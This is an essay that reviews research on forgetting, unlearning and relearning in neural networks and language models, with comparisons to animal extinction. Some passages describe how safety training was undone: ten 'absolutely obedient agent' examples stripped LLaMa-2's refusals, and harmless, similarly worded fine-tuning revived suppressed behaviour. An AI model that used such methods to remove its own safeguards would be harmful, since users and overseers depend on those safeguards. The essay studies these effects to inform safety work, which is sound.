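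Accuracy on the first task fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within the first 150 steps of training on the second. The researchers doubted that so few steps, in a run of 62,500, could erase facts about 100,000 people. So they took copies of the model from all stages of training, retrained each one on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. The retraining included no facts about the people in the test, so a copy that had lost those facts would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100 per cent, and the copy from the end of training scored 96 per cent. If anything, these figures understate the recovery, because the test after retraining required the whole answer to be correct, while the earlier score of 10 per cent counted only the first token.

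Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, a loss of performance in a network whose underlying knowledge is still stored and recoverable. They argue that answering a question takes both knowledge and task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of task, and that the early steps of new training undo the alignment but not the knowledge. Changes in the network's weights give this view some support. The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as training on the first task had, as would be expected if they were undoing that training. Later steps changed the lower layers in almost unrelated directions.

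The researchers therefore froze the lower layers during the second task, which raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 per cent. Elastic weight consolidation reached only 13 per cent, while replaying a fifth of the old data reached 77. So even the frozen model failed to answer many questions whose answers it probably still stored.

The same paper reports a test on LLaMa-2-7B-Chat, a model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on ten examples that recast the model as an absolutely obedient agent lowered its score on a safety test from 100 per cent to 0. Fine-tuning it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised the score to about 99 per cent. Zheng and colleagues take this as another case of spurious forgetting. It is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because the ten refusals were examples of the behaviour the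 test measured. Showing that the old safety training had survived would also require testing how well a model without such training learns to refuse from the same ten examples.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

The term "task alignment" describes what the model lost but doesn't explain how a few updates can remove it. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for one kind of case. They too used invented people, but split the possible answers to each question, such as hometown or employer, into two halves. Answers for the people in set A came from one half, and answers for those in set B came from the other. They trained a transformer on both sets together, then on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

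Recall of set A fell to 53 per cent by step 30. It then climbed back to 93 per cent, although the training data no longer included anyone from set A, and afterwards declined slowly to 75 per cent. In a transformer without some of the usual layers, recall initially fell further, to 12 per cent. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined only gradually, to 94 per cent after 1,000 steps.

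Overlap explains the collapse, as it explained interference in the linear memory. All questions about hometowns look alike apart from the name, so they produce similar patterns of activity inside the network. Palit and colleagues built a miniature model in which each fact's input has one part common to all facts and one part of its own. Any two inputs then overlap by roughly the same amount, α, and an update on the new facts moves the internal pattern of every old fact in the same way:

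change in an old pattern ≈ −(step size) × α × (average error on the new facts)

At first the model predicts answers from both halves, while the new answers all lie in one. The errors therefore all push the model towards that half, and the rest of each error mostly cancels out in the average. With 128 new facts and an α of 0.5, as in the miniature model, the shared error acts on every pattern with a weight of 0.5, while the error specific to one fact acts on that fact's own pattern with a weight of only 1/128. The network therefore learns which half to favour long before it learns where each person lives.

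Suppose someone in set A comes from Lyon. Before fine-tuning, the model gives "Lyon" a score of 6, another city in the same half 3, and the highest-scoring city in the other half 1. If the common shift adds 7 to every city in the other half, that last city now scores 8 and the model gives it as the answer, which is wrong. But "Lyon" still scores higher than the other city in its own half, by 6 to 3. This is close to what happened in the transformer. When accuracy on the old facts was at its lowest, 97 per cent of them still had their correct answer ranked first within its own half.

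The recovery depends on normalization, a standard step in transformers that rescales each internal pattern to a fixed length. Any growth in the common part of a pattern then comes at the expense of the individual part, which distinguishes one person from another. If the individual part has length 1 and the common shift has length s, the individual part keeps 1 ÷ √(1 + s²) of its size after rescaling, which is 0.71 for a shift of 1 and 0.45 for a shift of 2. The shift grows or shrinks according to the sign of

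σ × g_common − s × g_individual

where σ is the length of the individual part. The two g terms measure how far the common and the individual part favour the new facts' correct answers over what the model currently predicts. Early in training, the individual parts of the new facts point to wrong answers, so g_individual is negative. Shrinking those parts helps, and the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new people, g_individual becomes positive. By then g_common is near zero, because the common part can favour a half but cannot pick a city within it. The expression turns negative, and training withdraws the shift from new and old facts alike. When Palit and colleagues removed normalization from the miniature model, the old facts collapsed and never came back.

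The slow decline afterwards has a different cause. The individual parts of the inputs overlap slightly and haphazardly, so each update also shifts each old fact in its own direction. Nothing in the training corrects these shifts, so they accumulate as long as the new facts produce errors.

If the common shift causes the collapse, removing it should restore the answers. Palit and colleagues measured the average change in scores across the old facts about each attribute and subtracted it. This raised recall at the lowest point of the collapse from 53 to 99 per cent. The slow decline remained, which supports the division into two processes.

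They then tried a real pretrained model, OLMo 2, with a billion weights. It had learned its facts from ordinary text, so the researchers could not isolate a shift in the same way. They turned to the weight changes. The change in any layer's weights is a sum of simple components, each of which links one pattern of input to one pattern of output, and they removed the largest component from each. They did this after training on invented people and, in a separate run, after training on real products and their manufacturers:

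| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after removal | New facts recalled | New facts after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87 per cent of the old facts. Removing a random component of the same size changed nothing, so the largest component had a specific role in hiding the old facts. It also carried some of the new learning, as the last column shows, but removing it did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. When the model trained on products had reached 34 per cent on the new facts, it recalled 73 per cent of the old ones, while an edited model with the same score on the new facts recalled 88 per cent.

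With real products, recall of the old facts never recovered by itself. Palit and colleagues suggest that this is because a product's name gives some clue to its maker, while an invented person's name gives none to her employer. The common part of the pattern would then keep helping with the new facts, so training would not remove it. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model. If they are right, forgetting that reverses itself may be uncommon in practice, because most real facts have some regularity like this.

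### Fast suppression and slow loss

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained much longer and measured when the underlying knowledge starts to disappear. They used an artificial grammar that builds strings of 16 symbols in four levels. One symbol at the top expands into a pair, each of those expands into another pair, and so on. In the main experiment, each symbol had six permitted expansions, which worked like synonyms. They pretrained a small transformer on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on strings that used only three of the six expansions.

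If a model learned both British and American spelling and then trained only on American text, one could test whether it still writes "colour" and, separately, whether it still treats "colour" as the same word as "color" when reading. Luo and colleagues ran analogous tests. Their generation probe counts how often the strings a model generates use a deleted rule. Their representation probe replaces a permitted expansion in the input with a deleted synonym and checks whether the model's internal activity stays the same.

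The model soon stopped using the deleted rules when it wrote, and their share fell from half to nearly zero. But its internal activity still represented the deleted expansions as synonyms of the permitted ones, and the model could still use them to predict what came next. This understanding also broke down, but only after orders of magnitude more training.

The learning rate affected the two losses differently. The time to suppression was proportional to 1 ÷ (learning rate), and the time until the representations decayed was proportional to 1 ÷ (learning rate)². Luo and colleagues explain this by the way the weights move. The training method they used, Adam, makes every step about as large as the learning rate. If the steps all go the same way, a weight travels a distance of (learning rate × number of steps). If their direction varies at random, many of them cancel out, and the typical distance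 is (learning rate × the square root of the number of steps). To travel a distance of 0.01, a weight needs:

| Learning rate | Steps in a constant direction | Steps in random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00005 | 200 | 40,000 |

On this account, the training data consistently push the model to stop using the deleted rules but don't push it to keep or lose its representations of them. Those representations decay because random differences between batches of training data keep shifting the weights. To test this, the researchers changed the training so that it no longer lowered the probability of symbols that were already very unlikely. The representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so the continued suppression wasn't the cause. When the researchers added a strong enough pull back towards the pretrained weights, the model stopped using the deleted rules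 just as quickly but kept its representations of them throughout.

Halving the learning rate doubles the time it takes to suppress the old behaviour but quadruples the time it takes for the old knowledge to decay, so fine-tuning at a lower rate keeps that knowledge hidden but intact for longer. This may be why Jain and colleagues saw damage to the old ability only at their higher learning rate. If so, their conclusion that fine-tuning rarely alters underlying abilities holds for fairly short training at a low learning rate, but may not hold for longer runs.

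How much fine-tuning it takes to erase old behaviour depends on the case. Luo and colleagues also pretrained a model with 34 million weights on text that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, and its internal handling of French began to deteriorate after about step 100. At step 100 it could still recover its French almost immediately. From step 1,000 on, it relearned French almost as slowly as a model that had seen only English. Pretraining had lasted 100,000 steps, so English-only training 1 per cent as long came close to erasing the model's French, as measured by how fast it relearned the language.

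### When relearning is slower than learning

Luo and colleagues tested relearning in the artificial grammar too, by training the model on the full grammar again and timing how soon it returned to using the deleted rules. When this retraining began after suppression but before the representations decayed, the model relearned the rules of the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. Rules at the lowest level always took longer to relearn than a new network took to learn them, even while the probe showed the model's representations intact, so relearning speed is not a reliable measure of erasure.

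The explanation is that relearning also has to undo the suppression. A new network learns the lowest-level rules in very few steps, so stored knowledge can save little time. It also starts by giving each of the 24 symbols a probability of about 1 in 24 (a natural logarithm of −3.2). A fine-tuned model might give a symbol that only a deleted rule allows a probability of one in a million (−13.8), and relearning has to raise it from there. Further fine-tuning lowers that probability even more, so relearning took longer the later it started. This slowdown began before the representations had decayed.

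Relearning time therefore depends on both how much a learner has kept and how strongly it suppresses that knowledge. Bouton suspected the same of the rats that relearned slowly after very long extinction. With the network, unlike the rats, the researchers could examine internal activity and confirm that the knowledge was still there. They ran this test on only one network, though, so the exact timings deserve little weight.

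Fast relearning can also mislead if the comparison is poor. The model that had seen only English learned French faster than a network with random weights, presumably because the languages have much in common. Someone who compared the fine-tuned model only with a random network would have concluded that it retained French, when its English training alone might have explained the speed. The right comparison is a model with the same training apart from the knowledge in question, as the definition of erasure also requires.

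### Fine-tuning compared with extinction

Fine-tuning often leaves old knowledge in place while the behaviour disappears, and so does extinction in animals. This makes it tempting to treat them as the same process. The four ways in which an extinguished response returns allow a more detailed comparison:

| Return of a response in animals | Nearest result in fine-tuned networks |
|---|---|
| Rapid reacquisition, after renewed training | Close: models often relearn old abilities faster than models that never had them |
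| Renewal, in a changed context | Mixed: a different prompt can restore a lost ability, but examples of deleted rules did not |
| Reinstatement, after the outcome alone | Loose: training on some old items restores others |
| Spontaneous recovery, after time alone | None while the weights and input stay the same |

Rapid reacquisition is the closest match, down to the exceptions just described.

As a parallel to renewal, Palit and colleagues cite work by Kotha and others in which changing the prompt brought back abilities that fine-tuning had apparently removed. A prompt is a fair counterpart to the rat's box, since both are part of what the learner perceives when it responds. Luo and colleagues tried something similar in their grammar by giving the fine-tuned model the first half of a string written partly with deleted rules. The model interpreted it correctly but continued almost entirely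 with permitted rules. This was a hard test of renewal because the cue was much weaker than the box is for a rat that received shocks there. The original grammar picked each expansion independently, so one deleted rule had never predicted another.

Reinstatement has only a rough equivalent in neural networks. Zheng and colleagues retrained their model on half of the old people and recovered its answers about the rest. In the miniature model of Palit and colleagues, replaying 16 of the 128 old facts at the lowest point of the collapse raised recall of the others from 17 to 50 per cent. But the retraining used complete questions and answers of the old kind, which is more like pairing shocks with a different tone than giving the rat shocks alone, as reinstatement does.

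Spontaneous recovery has no direct counterpart in neural networks, because time does not change a model's weights. A model stored on a disk for ten days will assign the same probabilities to the same input as before, whereas a rat's fear can return in full over that period. Bouton's view of elapsed time as a kind of context suggests a partial exception. If a model's input includes the date, its answers may change as the date does, but only because the input has changed.

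The recovery that Palit and colleagues observed looks like spontaneous recovery, since the old facts never reappear in training. Harvey and Stone's 1996 paper *Unicycling Helps Your French* used that name for a similar effect, in which networks regained old associations by learning unrelated ones. But these answers came back because of further training. The equivalent for a rat would be a fear that came back because extinction continued, and Bouton's experiments don't show that.

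The training also differs. In extinction, the rat keeps hearing the old tone, whereas the models of Zheng and Palit and their colleagues never saw the old questions during fine-tuning. Learning about other people interfered with their old answers, which resembles the word-list experiments more than extinction. Fine-tuning a story model to stop writing twists is closer to extinction, because the training keeps putting the model in situations where it would have written a twist, but favours something else.

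Still, there is a promising similarity in that both learners spare old associations by assigning part of the error to something present on every trial. In the error-correcting model of conditioning, half of the change during extinction fell on the box where it took place, so the tone lost less of its strength. In the miniature network, much of the early change falls on the part that all inputs share, so the individual facts keep most of their strength. However, a rat can leave the box, while a question about a hometown contains the shared part whenever it is asked in the usual form. If the parallel holds, an unusually worded question should revive an old fact more readily than one worded in the usual way. None of these four studies tested that prediction.

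Extinction and fine-tuning may also differ in what happens after very long training. Studies of rats conflict on whether prolonged extinction erases a fear. The evidence that prolonged fine-tuning wears away a network's old knowledge is more direct, because researchers can follow the decay inside the model. Luo and colleagues attribute the decay to random movement of weights that training keeps adjusting. Their experiments do not address whether anything similar happens to a rat's synapses during extinction.

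### Small models and supervised training

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial ones. The grammar model had about 13 million weights. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned two models from the Qwen2.5-Coder programming family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to drop certain formatting habits, but found similar separate timescales only "in limited cases". The largest models in the four studies had seven or eight billion weights. Tests on them showed that retraining or later tasks revived old behaviour, but nobody measured how long the knowledge inside them would last.

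Using invented people and grammars lets researchers know exactly what a model has learned, which makes the recovery tests convincing. But such artificial data lack the many connections between facts found in ordinary text, and the experiment with real products suggests that these connections can change the outcome. A fact that appears in thousands of different training sentences may well be harder to hide or erase than a birthday that appears in a few stock phrases.

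All four studies used supervised fine-tuning. Developers of deployed systems also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which disturbed old abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did in a comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues. Reinforcement learning might therefore keep old behaviour hidden, but not erased, for even longer. Luo and colleagues leave that question to future work.

Erasure is also harder to test in large models. The best test compares the model with one that never learned the material. For a small network, this takes one more training run, but for a leading commercial model it would mean repeating pretraining on trillions of words with the material left out. Researchers who study such models usually have to rely on probes, altered prompts and retraining, each of which can miss knowledge that is still there.

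## Removing knowledge from a model on purpose

Ordinary fine-tuning often hides old knowledge long before it erases any, so developers cannot remove knowledge from a model just by training it until it stops mentioning it. Machine unlearning is a family of methods intended to remove such knowledge. Much of the early research responded to European privacy law. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi recount in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (2025) that Mario Costeja González won a case in 2014 that made Google Spain drop outdated information about his past financial difficulties from its search results. Removing such information from a neural network is harder than deleting a search link because the network does not store it as a separate entry. Developers now also want to remove copyrighted text, false claims and dangerous knowledge.

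### The retrained model as the standard

By the usual standard, a model has unlearned some data if it behaves like a model retrained from scratch without that data. The surest way to meet this standard is to retrain the model, which researchers call exact unlearning. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes a version that takes less computation. Engineers split the training data into, for example, ten parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. When someone withdraws a document, the engineers retrain only the model trained on it, which takes about a tenth of the computation. But large models get much of their ability from learning from all the data together, and splitting the data prevents this.

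Most methods therefore approximate retraining by fine-tuning the trained model towards what the retrained model would presumably do. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs gradient descent backwards so that the error on the unwanted data rises. Suppose a model gives "Astana" a probability of 0.90 and its developers want it to forget this answer. With the logarithmic error and a step of size 1 taken directly on the scores, the first step lowers the score of "Astana" by only 0.10. The steps grow as the probability falls, and at a probability of 0.10 a step lowers the score by 0.90. The error has no upper limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point and eventually ruins the model. Many methods therefore also train the model on material it should keep.

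This standard is hard to apply because developers who skip the retraining have no retrained model for comparison. Liu asks how a language model should answer questions about Joe Biden without the knowledge that he is a politician. Admitting ignorance and confidently giving a wrong answer are both plausible. The order of the original training also matters. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) compared models that had been trained on the same data in different orders and then underwent the same unlearning. Their behaviour diverged after only a few steps, so at most one of them could match the retrained model.

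Outsiders may also be unable to check whether a developer has complied. Suppose a network with one weight learns from three examples, in which the inputs 1, 2 and 3 have the outputs 2, 4 and 6. The weight ends up at 2 with or without the third example, so nobody can tell from the weight whether the developer left that example out. Liu concludes that even exact unlearning may be impossible to prove from the weights alone.

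This standard can't be applied to people, because no one can compare a woman with a copy of her who never had a particular experience. The returning driver in Dover could be compared only with a French driver, and the two differ in much more than her ten years on British roads. Experimenters come closer when they randomly assign people or animals to have an experience or not, but the result is an average difference between groups, which doesn't show what one individual still retains. With a small network, researchers can train a copy that never had the experience, so they can define "forgotten" more exactly for a network than anyone can for a person.

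### Removed names that came back

Some models that have unlearned information recover it after training on harmless data that does not contain it, an effect known as benign relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a model unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. Those descriptions did not include the passage, so the model must still have stored it.

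Yoon and colleagues found a flaw in earlier evidence that further training restores removed knowledge best when the training text is about the same topic. The sets of training text differed in size, and larger sets produced more updates. When the researchers gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the best result during training, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. Meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge of Harry Potter as text about the books did.

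They suspected that sentence form mattered more than topic. To test this, they used 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A language model with seven billion weights had learned all of them, and the researchers made it unlearn ten of the authors. They then gave it one of two kinds of harmless training and checked whether it would again supply the ten authors' full names:

| Questions | Example | Similarity to the removed questions |
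|---|---|---|
| Same authors, other questions | Where was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born? | 0.23 |
| Other authors, same kind of question | What is the full name of the author born in Taipei? | 0.45 |

The similarity score counts how many single-character edits turn one text into the other, divides by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1. Turning "colour" into "color" takes one edit, and the longer word has six letters, so the score is 0.83.

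With all three unlearning methods the researchers tried, training on questions about other authors restored the removed names more readily than training on questions about the same authors, even though the latter questions could contain those names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on questions about other authors were enough to bring the names back, while many updates on questions about the same authors restored nothing.

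Yoon and colleagues attribute the result to the wording that the removed answers shared. The answers all began with words like "The full name of the author is" before giving a name, and unlearning lowered the probability of this opening far more than that of the names. The model stopped producing the opening, so it never reached the name. Training on other authors restored the opening, and the model then produced the old names again. Something similar happened in the small network of Palit and colleagues, where much of the early change affected the part that all inputs had in common.

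The two kinds of training differ in more than syntax. One also trains the model to give full names, which might be what revives the old answers. A further experiment makes this less likely. The researchers reworded the removed questions in many ways before unlearning, which cut their similarity to the harmless ones from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning with the reworded questions, the names did not return, although the harmless training still asked for full names. The model also kept more of what it was meant to keep, with an average score of 0.31 on the remaining authors, compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning.

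Benign relearning doesn't always happen. In a controlled test in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a model still did not output a secret after further training that left the secret out, but did after training that included it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests why some models are vulnerable. In small networks whose weights researchers could interpret, unlearning often left the weights close to their old values, and later training on unrelated material largely reversed the change.

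### Distilling into a fresh network

If old knowledge survives in weights that have barely changed, starting again with new weights should help remove it. One way to do this is distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers already use distillation to make models that are cheaper to run.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first used distillation to test the behavioural standard. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. By that standard, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster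 than the oracle did. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to reproduce the oracle's outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The researchers found the same pattern when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division.

The slowing effect of suppression that Luo and colleagues found is unlikely to explain this difference, because all the models had nearly the same outputs before relearning and so suppressed Korean to about the same degree. The difference must have come from what remained in their weights. A model can therefore behave like a retrained one and still fail the stricter test for erasure.

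Developers of a large model usually have no oracle, meaning a model trained without the unwanted data. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning methods first and then distilled each unlearned model into a new student. The students relearned the unwanted abilities much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the data. Distillation gave less protection against relearning when the first step had worked less well. In arithmetic, the best unlearning method left 80 per cent accuracy on the wanted problems and 1.3 per cent on the unwanted ones. Another method, which left 62 per cent on the wanted problems and 6.8 per cent on the unwanted ones, produced a less resistant student.

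Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

damaged weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

α sets how much of the old weight to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0.6, β at 0.1, an old weight of 2 and a random number of 0.5, the damaged weight is 0.83. A larger α makes removal more durable but the repair longer. At its strongest, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. That is still far more than fine-tuning needs. In a test on Gemma 2, an existing model with two billion weights, it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.88 per cent on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since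 it used only 0.015 per cent as much data as the original pretraining.

The closest human parallel to distillation is teaching. A teacher can pass on everything she knows except a family secret. Her pupil isn't hiding the secret, because he never heard it, but the teacher still knows it. Likewise, distillation into a fresh student removes nothing from the original network, so it protects no one if the developer releases that network too.

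### Leaving the data out from the start

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the more direct approach of never showing a model the unwanted material. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and others without documents that might bear on biological threats. A list of key terms flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier then put some of the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation for training and did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

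The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, whereas safeguards added after pretraining have generally failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid a leading suppression method. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. To measure what the models knew, they removed test questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original four-option test.

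Lee and colleagues consider precise filtering impractical at the scale of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues accepted imprecision, and their strictest filter discarded more than 8 per cent of documents, including harmless ones. Such filtering is feasible for a developer about to train a new model, but it cannot help with a model that already exists.

Filtering has two other limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its input. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works better for facts because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no particular knowledge to be rude or agree to a harmful request, but their own experiments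 concerned only facts.

### Two comparisons with human forgetting

Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, want unlearning to resemble human forgetting more closely. They propose letting people ask a developer to remove a piece of knowledge instead of particular training examples. For example, a model might lose the ability to recognise pointers, a breed of dog, but still recognise dogs. They compare this to how people forget details but keep the general idea.

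The comparison with human memory supports the goal of removing a detail from a network while keeping the category it belongs to. Human memory is evidence that a learner can forget in this way, and a company or regulator will often want this result. Tan and Gong also make the practical argument, which does not depend on psychology, that most people who might request such a removal have no access to the training data. But the comparison doesn't establish that a network will forget in this way, or that any method has made one do so.

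Human forgetting is even less useful as a standard of success. Tan and Gong's proposal does not use the retrained model, and they admit that it is hard to distinguish erasure from suppression. Human forgetting offers little help in making that distinction, since even an extinguished fear can return. A privacy regulator should not be satisfied with a model whose forgotten data could return in the same way. Tan and Gong accept that removing particular data remains essential for privacy, so the two kinds of request can coexist.

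The distillation work prompted one reader to write in an online discussion that human memories also seem to become inaccessible without disappearing. The reader mentioned Marcel Proust, whose narrator recovers his childhood memories when he tastes a cake dipped in tea, and the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who described patients whose lost memories came back. To the reader, natural and artificial networks seemed to have arrived at the same way of working.

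In both people and networks, failure to produce a memory is poor evidence that it has gone. Researchers can establish this for networks by experiment, without the comparison to Proust. Showing that the two also work alike would take evidence about how the memories become blocked and how they return. Proust's narrator needed only a cue, the taste of the cake, whereas the bilingual model regained its Korean through further training, which changed its weights. A closer parallel would be a model that gives a removed answer when someone rewords the question. Yoon and colleagues report that other researchers have observed this. Even then, researchers know exactly what the model learned and can check the recovered answer against it. A person's recovered memory may be partly a reconstruction, and often nobody has a record to compare it with.

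### Whether the methods serve their ethical aims

Aslam and colleagues argue that developers may owe others a duty to make a model forget, even though people have no similar duty to forget. It would be unreasonable to demand that a friend completely forget something embarrassing, because she can't, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But a developer can retrain a model without certain data, so it may be reasonable to demand this of a developer.

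They distinguish three outcomes: a system may never have had the information or have lost it exactly; it may have lost it imperfectly; or it may still have it and not act on it, which is suppression. They argue that developers often deliver one of the weaker outcomes when the people affected want, and may deserve, the strongest. Their example is Dorian, an invented man whom anonymous posts falsely accuse of fraud. The posts have disappeared from the web, but a language model trained on them repeats the accusations. Approximate unlearning may stop this, but it doesn't guarantee that the accusations will never return. Through benign relearning, a company that fine-tunes the model for an innocent purpose might revive them without knowing they ever existed.

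Aslam and colleagues also argue that even a perfect filter on a model's output would not answer every complaint. They compare it to a state that records its citizens' movements but promises never to use the records. The argument is persuasive when holding the information is itself wrong, as it may be with private data, but less so for dangerous knowledge. The concern there is what someone could do with the knowledge, so a filter that never failed would be enough.

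Some dispute the common view that exact unlearning, by retraining a model without the unwanted data, is infeasible. Before releasing version 2.0 of its image generator Stable Diffusion, Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model. It did not remove the work of artists who objected to the model's imitating their styles. The company could evidently retrain without a category of images when it wanted to. But removing one category from a planned new version is much easier than retraining whenever an individual asks. Liu suggests collecting requests and meeting them all at the next scheduled retraining, which would make individual requests easier to handle. Neither approach affects copies of earlier versions that people have already downloaded.

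Aslam and colleagues recommend that developers state which of the three outcomes they aim for and justify any choice weaker than the first. They support this with philosophical argument and a few examples, but they did not survey the people affected to learn what they would accept. Still, the recommendation would prevent a developer from describing suppression as removal.

### What follows for safety training

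Safety training commonly teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. It is meant to suppress the answers rather than remove the knowledge behind them. Yoon and colleagues found that training on harmless, similarly worded questions reversed the effects of safety training far more easily than those of unlearning.

So when a dangerous behaviour no longer appears in tests, that alone doesn't show whether the model has lost it or could still produce it. This is true even if the model behaves just like one that never learned the behaviour, as the bilingual model did. O'Brien and colleagues cite a growing view among safety researchers that a model's inability to do something is convincing only if it persists through varied attempts to restore the ability.

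How much it matters whether knowledge is removed or only suppressed depends partly on who can change the weights. If a company keeps them private and fixed, suppression may be enough, provided that it holds up against whatever users type. Once other people can download and fine-tune the model, their fine-tuning may bring the knowledge back even if nobody intends it to. The company's own updates may do the same, even those meant only to improve the model's writing style. Filtering the training data has not reliably prevented tendencies such as a readiness to help with harmful requests, so developers have even less reason to assume that safety training has removed them.

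## When forgetting helps new learning

Developers usually remove knowledge from a model to protect other people, but losing part of what they had learned can also help some networks learn new material better. Some training rules also include a step that works as unlearning. These cases are the strongest support for the claim that learning requires unlearning.

Forgetting helped if a network that forgot something then learned better than a similar network that forgot nothing. Showing that forgetting was necessary is harder, because it requires ruling out every method that would have kept the old knowledge and done as well.

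### Rules with an unlearning step

A Hopfield network, named after the physicist John Hopfield, stores patterns such as small black-and-white pictures. It has one unit for each pixel, with a value of 1 for white and −1 for black, and a weight between every two units. In a network of N units, storage sets the weights like this:

weight between units i and j = (1/N) × sum over all patterns of (value of i × value of j)

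The weight between two units is positive if they have the same value in most of the patterns. Recalling a picture starts with setting the units to a damaged version of it. Each unit then switches to the value determined by the weighted sum of the others, and this repeats until no unit changes.

But the network can also settle into spurious memories, which are mixtures of stored patterns. For example, three stored pictures can produce a fourth in which each pixel has the colour it has in at least two of the three. The number of mixtures grows far faster than the number of stored patterns, and the network can get stuck in them.

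Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018), in *Dreaming neural networks*, describe a remedy that Hopfield proposed with Feinstein and Palmer in 1983. Start the network from random values and let it settle, which will usually land it in a mixture. Do this many times, then subtract a small part of the average result from the weights:

new weight = old weight − (ε/N) × average of (value of i × value of j)

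This is the storage rule with a minus sign, and ε sets its strength. Repeating the procedure gradually removes the traps and improves recall.

Unlearning a mixture also weakens real memories, though less. The network settles into low-energy states, and subtracting a mixture raises the energy of every state in proportion to the square of its overlap with that mixture. The mixture's overlap with itself is 1. For random pictures, each of the three originals agrees with the mixture at about three-quarters of the pixels and disagrees at the rest, so its overlap is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and its energy rises by only a quarter as much. Small doses of unlearning can remove the mixture before they do much harm to the originals.

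A standard Hopfield network can hold about 0.14 random patterns per unit, or 140 in a network of 1,000 units. The theoretical limit for networks of this kind is one per unit. Fachechi and colleagues reach that limit with a model that learns while "awake" and then, in a "sleep" phase, removes mixtures of the stored patterns while reinforcing the patterns themselves.

The sevenfold gain therefore comes from unlearning and reinforcement together, and unlearning is not the only way to get it. Fachechi and colleagues prove that their weights converge, with high probability, on a particular matrix, which anyone with all the patterns can calculate directly. A network that started with those weights would have no mixtures to remove. The network was also never supposed to learn the mixtures, so removing them is a poor model for losing French in order to learn Spanish.

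Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison suggested, also in 1983, that the brain does something similar in REM sleep, the phase with rapid eye movements in which people often dream. They argued that this phase may delete irrelevant information that the brain has stored involuntarily. The Hopfield result shows that such deletion would help one kind of network, but it can't show that deletion happens in dreams. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, sleep instead revives and strengthens memories. Both could be true, and Fachechi and colleagues assign deletion to REM sleep and strengthening to deeper, slow-wave sleep.

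In the Boltzmann machine, a relative of the Hopfield network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski developed in the 1980s, every update includes some unlearning. The machine learns how probable different combinations of values are. Its rule compares the data with the states that the machine produces when it runs freely:

change in weight = learning rate × (correlation in the data − correlation in the machine's own states)

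The correlation of two units is the average product of their values. Suppose a machine has only two units and one weight w, and the units agree in 80 per cent of the training examples. The correlation in the data is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The second term, the machine's own correlation, is tanh(w), which is 0 when w is 0 and approaches 1 as w grows. The weight starts at 0, so the second term is also 0 at first, and the weight rises. When w reaches about 0.69, the machine's correlation is also 0.6, so the two terms cancel and learning stops. Without the second term, the weight would keep growing until the two units almost always agreed, and it would never stop.

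The second term removes whatever the machine produces more often than it appears in the data. Fine-tuning a language model on "Nur-Sultan" did the same when it lowered the score of "Astana" by the probability the model had given that name. So this kind of unlearning is part of the rule. But it removes only expectations that the current training data contradict, so replaying old examples can protect old knowledge here too.

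### A head start that lowers the final score

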